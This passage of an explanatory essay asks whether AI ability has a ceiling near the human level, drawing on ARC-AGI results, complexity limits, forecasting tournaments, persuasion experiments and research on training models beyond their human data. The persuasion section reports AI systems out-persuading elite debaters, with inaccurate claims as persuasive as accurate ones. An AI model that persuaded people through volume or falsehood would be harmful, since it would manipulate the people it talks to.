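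### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet designed a series of tests to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is or how to count, and each one comes with little to learn from. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares, works out the rule that transforms one into another, and applies it to a new grid. Willison, a software developer whose blog collects Chollet's remarks, quotes him as calling the first version the "most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". (Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.)

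Towell accepted people's lead on these puzzles as evidence that human learning is close to the optimum. He gave the human score as about 85% and wrote that AI systems scored much lower, but that comparison is now out of date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles and 90.4% on the second.

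The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. People solved all 135 games without any preparation. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring worked at the launch. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* moves and the machine takes *a* moves, the machine scores

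(h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1

The score compares the number of moves a machine takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person took 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Moves count only if they change the game, so time spent thinking between them doesn't affect the score. This makes the score a fairly direct measure of how much experience the player needs, independent of speed.

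Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an official harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly too.

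Chollet accepted general settings like these if every customer can use them and testers report them, but he did not accept harnesses built for the test. With a harness hand-designed for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists several of the scores from the months after the launch, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results.

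| Model | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | Official | 0.43% | Alberto |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Official | 1.5% | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard (the model keeps notes of its choice) | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
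| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter (keeps reasoning, summarises long sessions) | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

The best results for GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the other. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats cost per task as a key measure of efficiency but does not include it in the score. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

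These results are compatible with Chollet's ratio having a maximum near the human level or far above it, because the scoring gives no credit for beating the human standard. A machine that needed half as many moves as the best person would get the same 100% as one that only equalled the standard. Any chart of these scores will therefore level off at the human level, even if machines keep improving. ARC Prize separately reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, but that figure doesn't show how many fewer.

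Chollet's definition also counts the experience a system had before the test, and by that measure machines still look inefficient. A language model learns from far more text than any person could read, and some of its training may resemble the test. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Astra came later still, so the same doubt applies to it. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The best machines now learn a new game from about as little experience as people do, but they needed an enormous amount of earlier experience to be able to do so.

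A person can learn a new game quickly and still be far from the best possible learner. To measure how far, testers would have to remove the cap and compare each player's number of moves with the fewest in which anyone could reliably work out the rules and win.

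## Hard problems and unpredictable events as limits

A player who learned every game in the fewest possible moves would still gain little from that skill if the next problem was too hard for anyone or its outcome depended on chance. These limits come from the problems themselves, so they apply to people and machines alike. They could create something close to a human-level ceiling if they made intelligence beyond the human level nearly worthless, whatever the maximum on a formal scale.

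### What a thousand times more power buys

Suppose a chess program looks ahead by following every legal move, and each position offers 35 of them. One half-move ahead (a move by one player) there are 35 positions to examine, two half-moves ahead there are 1,225, and *d* half-moves ahead there are 35^d. If the program gets 1,000 times more computing power, the number of extra half-moves it can see, *x*, satisfies

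35^x = 1,000, so x = log 1,000 ÷ log 35 ≈ 1.9

A thousandfold increase in speed lets a game-playing program look ahead about two more half-moves, one for each player. Another thousandfold increase, a millionfold in all, adds only two more. The gain depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*.

| Work needed for a problem of size n | What 1,000 times more computing buys |
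|---|---|
| n | Problems 1,000 times as large |
| n² | Problems about 32 times as large |
| n³ | Problems 10 times as large |
| 2^n | About 10 more items |
| 35^n | About 2 more half-moves |

Extra speed makes a great difference in the first three rows and hardly any in the last two, but better judgement can help where speed can't. With enough computing power to examine a million positions, a program that tries all 35 moves can search about four half-moves ahead. A program that could immediately pick out the three moves worth examining could search more than twelve. To search that far by trying every move, the first program would need over twenty trillion times more computing power. Problems like this limit a machine that is only fast much more than one that can pick out the options worth examining.

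Forecasts of chaotic systems face a different limit, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If meteorologists measured the weather 1,000 times more precisely, the error would take about ten doublings, or 20 days, to grow to today's starting size, since 2^10 is 1,024. They would gain about 20 days of useful forecasts, and measurements a million times more precise would gain them about 40.

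The chess program already has all the information it needs and lacks only computing power, whereas a weather forecaster with unlimited computing power could still lack information. If two states of the atmosphere look identical to every instrument but lead to different weather next month, even a perfect reasoner can only give the odds.

### Diminishing returns

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used arguments of this sort against the idea that machine intelligence will run away exponentially. He didn't doubt that machines would surpass people, which he expected within 30 or 40 years. But he argued that an AI system could improve itself for ever without getting far, if each improvement was half as large as the last. If the first gain is half the starting level, the total approaches

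1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

so the system never quite doubles its intelligence.

Whether shrinking gains lead to a ceiling depends on how fast they shrink. Suppose a system starts at a level of 1 and first gains a half. If each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the system's level approaches 6. If the gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they also shrink, but the level grows without limit. Walsh observed diminishing returns in most AI systems of his day, but that is compatible with a low ceiling, a high one or none.

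The problems may also get harder as the solver improves. Walsh cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Allen called this the "complexity brake". Some problems are undecidable, meaning no amount of computing will solve them in general. Walsh granted that much of complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, describes worst cases, and that practical programs work well enough with heuristics, or rules of thumb. But he argued that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman machine will fail to solve some kinds of problem.

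### Four replies

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen answers the argument from complexity, beginning with the difference between worst cases and typical ones. A standard example of a hard problem is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Just 20 cities allow about 60 quadrillion routes, and in the worst case, the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of cities. Yet programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, because they can rule out nearly all the routes without examining them.

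Approximate answers to hard problems are often good enough. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

These examples show that machines can do well on hard problems, but also that a more intelligent machine might add little. If a delivery company already has a route within 0.05% of the best, even a superintelligence cannot shorten it by more than that. In route planning, existing software is already close to the ceiling, which is far beyond what anyone could reach with a map and a pencil.

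Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as how long each step takes. It describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger. With better code and specialised chips, one solver might be a million times faster than another even if the work grows in the same way for both. In the n² row of the table, the faster solver could handle problems a thousand times as large in the same time.

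Finally, a small advantage can decide a whole contest, as with the two construction firms bidding for the same work. Branwen calculates from their ratings that the chess program Komodo, as of 2016, would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. This reply works best when there are many rounds and an opponent to beat. Medical research has no such opponent, so a machine that can solve slightly larger problems than a human researcher may get only slightly further.

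Branwen was partly answering the technologist Ramez Naam, who had suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could then design a mind only 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the humans, or 70% of its own level. Branwen replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. He adds that improvements needn't continue forever to matter, as long as they stop well above the human level.

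### Where people stand

These limits apply to everyone, but people may still be far from them. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines could outdo people without solving hard problems in general. They would need only better rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution. Walsh saw no reason to think that human intelligence was close to the limit, but also little reason to think it was far below.

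Kaj Sotala considered the same question for prediction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He accepted that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, but noted that some things people once found unpredictable can now be predicted. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory, and now they are among the professionals whose judgement is reliable.

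The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock's team later ran a contest on questions about the coming months, such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. The best entrants, known as *superforecasters*, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other entrants were 100 days ahead. The two results are compatible because the contest didn't cover the distant future. Still, they show that it is hard to tell whether a task is impossible or people have just been doing it badly.

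Sotala expects machines to find further room for improvement. According to Klein's research, when people imagine how events will unfold, they can usually handle only about three causes and six steps, probably because their working memory is limited. A machine with more working memory could run much larger simulations and correct them when their predictions failed. It also wouldn't need to see very far ahead. Chess masters win by responding better than their opponents as the game develops, not by planning the whole game at the first move.

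### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further than Walsh and named two areas in which they think people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

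Their reason is what they call "irreducible error", the error that remains however good the forecaster is, because events are partly random. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, makes the idea more exact. For a yes-or-no question it is

2 × (p − o)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% will score 0.5. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody can know more than that. Over many such events, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.42, and one who says 60% will average 0.44. Even a perfect forecaster could improve on the second by only 0.02.

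How much of a forecast's error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can find out. Before ultrasound, even a doctor who was the best reasoner in the world could predict a baby's sex little better than a coin flip. Ultrasound removed most of that error by providing new information. A machine that reads far more than any person might likewise discover that an event that seemed 70% likely is nearly certain.

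Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people have important limitations, "notably speed", which they think explains why machines are so much better at chess. But they argue that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because few real tasks need fast reactions or long calculations. They also admit that their prediction is imprecise, because people have well-known minor weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probability estimates and limited patience, and it isn't clear how far AI would have to surpass people in these areas to count as meaningfully better.

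### Persuasion at two speeds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested several leading language models against people with strong reasons to do well. In three of their four experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each shift in opinion with the shift after a non-political chat.

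| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
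| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes only from the second experiment. The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average. People were well short of the limit on how much a typed conversation can change a stranger's opinion.

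The researchers then slowed the AI to about a debater's pace. In the first experiment, a debater's average reply was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's was 294 words long and began in under a second. A debater would need more than eight minutes to give a reply that long at the same pace. The slowed AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

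The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In this setting, speed and volume were the main difference between the machines and the most capable people. That supports one part of the case for a human-level ceiling, but it undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting a tie. They had picked persuasion as an area where people were near the limit and speed hardly mattered, but writing more in the same time was enough for the machines to beat world champions.

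The tie at equal speed is weaker evidence that persuasive skill itself has a ceiling. The debaters had prepared for about 16 hours on topics they had chosen. The researchers also told the AI to persuade by supplying information, a strategy that suits long messages. A newer model, or one trained to persuade in fifty words, might do better.

None of these conversations involved asking anyone to act against their own interests, which is what the prediction was about. The fourth experiment came closer by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily, and the same objection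 applies here. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for persuasion, though the reasoning behind the prediction looks much weaker than it did.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. There may be a limit to how much one conversation can change a person's long-term opinions, whether the persuader is a human or an AI.

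### Forecasting reaches parity

The forecasting results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction better, at least so far. Some earlier claims that AI matched the best human forecasters came from backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives such claims little weight because information about the outcome can leak into the model's research. In one backtest, the model beat a human crowd only after researchers statistically corrected its probabilities but not the crowd's. Live tournaments prevent the leak because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

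Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, projected in February that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap then closed faster than projected. Between January and April, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of ten leading bots.

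The bot team scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025, the equivalent score was −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.2 times as high as the bots did. The 95% confidence interval for the new score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so it is unclear which team was more accurate. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

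A second comparison, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came to a similar conclusion in July. AI systems then came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September, a seasonal forecasting contest between people and bots, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People came third and fourth, after taking the top two places in the previous contest. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the order a good deal.

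Bots have also made money on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. One developer's bot turned $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, this doesn't prove that the bot's judgement was better than the best people's. A skilled person may need hours to find a question with the wrong odds, and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the odds correct themselves. A bot can bet on hundreds of questions a week, so a small advantage on each adds up.

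A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the companies that build these bots, also attributes their success mainly to speed. The forecaster's article in Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says a language model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that people often rely on judgement because they have no time for a proper analysis. A bot has time to look up how often similar events have happened. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the tournament tables separate people from machines less clearly than they appear to.

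Bots would catch up with people and then stop improving if people were already close to the limit, but would keep improving if people were far from it. The results up to September 2026 can't show which is true, because they come from the moment when bots drew level with people. Alexander thinks what happens next is a good test of whether the human level is special. He expected to have a fair idea of the answer within a year of his July post, and a decisive answer within two.

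There is already some evidence that forecasts can be better than those of the best individuals. In the first year of Tetlock's contest, teams that shared information had Brier scores 0.05 to 0.10 better than people with similar training who worked alone. Working together would not have helped if every forecaster were already at the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for this by making their prediction mainly about teams, so a bot that beats every individual would not refute it.

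Harder kinds of questions may show the difference sooner. A conditional forecast estimates how one event would change the chance of another, such as whether a Democratic election victory would make a stock-market crash more likely. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these forecasts, though they expected it to improve gradually. Since some people do better on such questions, the machines' errors can't all be due to chance.

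## Whether learning from people limits machines to human ability

Chance and hard problems limit both people and machines, but the way machines learn may impose another limit on them alone. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote. The model reads part of a document and gives each possible next token a probability, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. A model that did this perfectly would continue a student's essay just as the student did, including the mistakes. This seems to imply that a model could write nothing better than the best that people can write.

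Two prominent researchers accept much of this argument. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they say that imitating people has not produced superhuman intelligence in many important fields, and probably can't on its own. They suggest that a model trained on the thoughts of people who lived 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the thoughts of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got from one way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world, and a model that only imitates them can't do that.

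### Predicting is harder than writing

A model that learns to predict people need not be limited to their ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, someone can pick the prime numbers 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that has read only "8,633 =" has to find the factors to predict what follows. With numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplying the primes is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product.

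Scientific papers pose a similar problem. The scientists ran the experiment and recorded the result, but a model that has read only the description of the method must predict it. Training therefore keeps rewarding better predictions long after a model has passed the human level.

Several readers who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed with this but thought Yudkowsky had claimed too much. A learner may never get very far with an endlessly difficult task. For example, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are predictors too, because their brains predict what they will sense next. No one could ever do that perfectly, yet learning to do it has given people only human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that any particular model will get past it.

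A model could also know more than its writing shows. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress whose character makes mistakes, where the actress may know better but the audience hears only the mistakes. If a model has learned more than the people it imitates, its developers still have to find a way to stop it from imitating those people.

### Averaging out mistakes

One way is to change how the model chooses among its predictions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. They left out games with players rated above 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The models learned only to predict the next character in the record of a game, and never saw a board or the rules. The researchers then measured each model's strength in 300 games against a chess program. The first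 two models both played at a rating of around 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from, which the researchers called *transcendence*.

The effect depends on a setting called *temperature*. A model with temperature T raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the model picks each move as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model at this temperature can't beat the best of those players, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

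At lower temperatures, the model chooses the most popular move more often. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the others divide evenly among three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99%. But if the other 60% of players all make the same blunder, the model will make it about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature in effect puts each move to a vote among the players, which removes mistakes that differ from player to player but keeps those that most players share.

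Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves were less varied, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. This may be why the third model did no better than its teachers. Another possible reason is that a small model playing without seeing the board can't get much beyond a rating of 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player, whoever it learns from. The researchers wrote that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

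### Pooling what people know

A model can also surpass its teachers by combining what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could have read about it before. They created simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones, and trained models on what the experts wrote.

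In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because about twenty experts agreed on each true answer while the rest mostly disagreed with each other. In a second experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the model's answers were almost perfect.

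The hardest test used questions that no expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a man was born and another might know who governs that town, but neither could say who governs the man's birthplace. The model could recall nearly all the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

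So a model trained on human text can reach conclusions that no person has reached, though the one in this experiment was not very good at it. If human text sets a ceiling, it is closer to what all the writers could work out together than to what the best of them could alone. Abreu and colleagues did not test whether a model could discover a skill that none of its teachers had, which probably requires learning from something other than people.

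### Learning from results

Go provided the classic demonstration. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games and began by playing at random. Before each move, it explored possible continuations, using a neural network to judge which were promising. This search usually found a better move than the one the network first suggested. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the better move immediately and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

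AlphaGo Zero soon beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its developers also trained a similar network on human games alone. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. A later version, AlphaZero, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play both games, according to Silver and Sutton. They admit that this kind of learning didn't carry over from games to open-ended problems in the real world, where nobody can write down one precise rule for success.

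Mathematics and programming are an intermediate case. They have no opponent, but a computer can often check the answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The checker may compare the final answer with a known solution or run the model's code on a set of tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. AlphaProof, a program that learned in a similar way, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

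These rewards don't depend on human judgement, so nothing in them favours stopping at the human level. But training can only reinforce a correct answer if the model sometimes finds one, so researchers dispute whether the method teaches models anything new.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They used a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Researchers usually estimate it by collecting *n* answers to a problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the number that are correct, *c*. Then

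pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If a model gives four answers and one is correct, there are six possible pairs, and three of them miss the correct answer. Its pass@2 for that problem is therefore 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Averaging over all the problems gives the model's score.

The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the untrained "base" models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of tries. In one mathematics test with 128 tries per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

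| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 10% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks much better on a single try, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes models more reliable at what they can already do and adds no new kinds of reasoning. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one test and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that a small model could learn new kinds of reasoning by copying a stronger model's worked solutions. This is little help to developers of the strongest model, because they have no stronger model to copy.

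Later work suggests that the total reflects both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, including some from a test kept out of the training data, but the model also lost the ability to solve some problems it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems in the hardest group, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but the base model may have been able to solve some of the problems it failed. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

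*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a training method that protects rare correct answers, and finds that most of the benefit comes from keeping the model able to solve problems it could solve before the training. If so, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw is partly a fault in the training methods that engineers can fix.

Evidence from inside the models is mixed too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning. Training mostly strengthened patterns that the base model already had, but 13 patterns were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. New patterns don't prove that the model can solve new problems, but they are hard to explain if training only makes existing skills more reliable.

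The distinction between new abilities and more reliable ones also matters less for long problems. Mistakes add up over a long argument for a model as they do for a person. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), making each step more reliable can therefore let a model solve problems it previously couldn't. A model trained this way may have learned no new kind of step, but it can prove long theorems that it would almost never have proved before.

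Even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right, the limit would be what the base model can do in a great many tries, and nobody has shown that this is the human level. They mostly studied fairly small models, and they suggested that longer training or more interaction with an environment might change the result. AI systems have since found proofs that no mathematician had found, so human text doesn't seem to set the limit, at least in mathematics.

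### Where nothing can check the answer

The argument from human data is strongest for work that no computer can check. Ord notes that much of the recent progress in AI has relied on verifiable rewards, and that without them "performance may plateau". He doubts that current designs could succeed at such work even with unlimited computing power. He doesn't say where the plateau would be, but Silver and Sutton give a reason to expect it near the human level. If people decide which of a model's answers are good, the model can't learn a strategy that is better than they realise, a limit Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling".

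Some kinds of work can be checked, but only slowly. A company finds out whether its strategy was good after several years, and a government may wait decades for the results of a school reform. Silver and Sutton propose training machines on measurable outcomes of this sort, such as exam results, a patient's resting heart rate or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but slow checks allow few trials. If each check takes a second, a developer running 1,000 at once can complete 86 million in a day, which is close to the number of proofs AlphaProof generated. If each takes a year, the developer completes only 1,000 in a year. Some trials can't be run in parallel at all, because there is only one atmosphere to experiment on. A machine could still learn to outdo people at such work, but it might learn slowly unless it could practise in an accurate simulation.

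For other kinds of work, people disagree about what a good result is, as critics do about novels and philosophers do about arguments. No measurement would settle these disagreements, however long anyone waited. It isn't clear what it would mean for a poem to be better than any reader could appreciate. It is also hard to judge which scientific question to work on, both because it can take years to find out whether a line of research was worthwhile and because scientists may disagree even then.

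A plateau in these fields would be higher than the level of the judges' own work. Most people can recognise a good meal they couldn't cook, and editors improve books they couldn't have written. Developers can also combine many judgements. If each judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But as with the chess players, this doesn't help with mistakes that most judges share. Progress would stall where people as a group could no longer tell which of two answers was better.

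There is little direct evidence from 2026 about whether learning from people is limiting machines to human ability. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are suggestive, because no automatic checker can tell whether an argument will change someone's mind. The AI's lead over elite debaters vanished when the researchers slowed it to their pace, as one would expect if it had stalled near the human level in skill but not in speed. But the experiments also measured changes of opinion, and a developer could use such measurements as a reward to train a more persuasive model.

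Whether human ability limits machines depends largely on whether the skills models learn from checkable problems carry over to problems that are hard to check. A model that has learned from millions of proofs to notice a gap in an argument might also notice gaps in a legal brief or a business plan, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. If such skills carry over, progress in mathematics and programming will improve models' work in other fields too. Otherwise, machines could be far better than people at proving theorems and still be no better than a good human adviser at deciding what a company should do next.

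## Brains, evolution and the width of the human range

Human intelligence evolved under constraints that machines don't share. A brain has to fit in a skull, pass through a birth canal and run on food. This is the most general reason to doubt that machines would stop at the human level. But some of these constraints affect only a brain's speed, and defenders of a human-level ceiling already accept that machines will be faster. Only the constraints on a brain's size and on how well its parts work together count against their view.

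### What a body allows

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest. For most of prehistory, people had to find that energy as food, and a child whose brain used more energy was more likely to starve in a bad year. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. That doesn't make it five million times as intelligent, since a brain may do far more with each watt, but its owners can buy more power if they expect the results to justify the cost.

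Birth limits the size of a baby's head, so most brain growth has to happen afterward. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and human infants are helpless for an unusually long time. Some biologists think the mother's energy supply, not the width of her pelvis, limits how long a pregnancy can last. Neither limit applies to machines, which can be as large as a building.

Neurons are also slow. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives their top firing rate as about 100 times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second. Some neurons fire several times faster than that, but the gap remains huge. This is mainly a difference in speed, but slow signals also limit how large a brain can be and still work as a single system. The fastest nerve fibres carry impulses at about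 100 metres a second, and many thin ones in the brain carry them at only about 1. Even at the faster speed, an impulse takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time.

A larger brain also needs more wiring. If every neuron were connected to every other, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Real brains avoid this by keeping most connections short, but then distant regions have less contact with each other. Thicker fibres would carry signals faster but take up more space. In fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises in proportion to diameter, so a fibre twice as fast has four times the cross-section. This extra volume makes the brain larger, so signals have further to travel and part of the gain in speed is lost.

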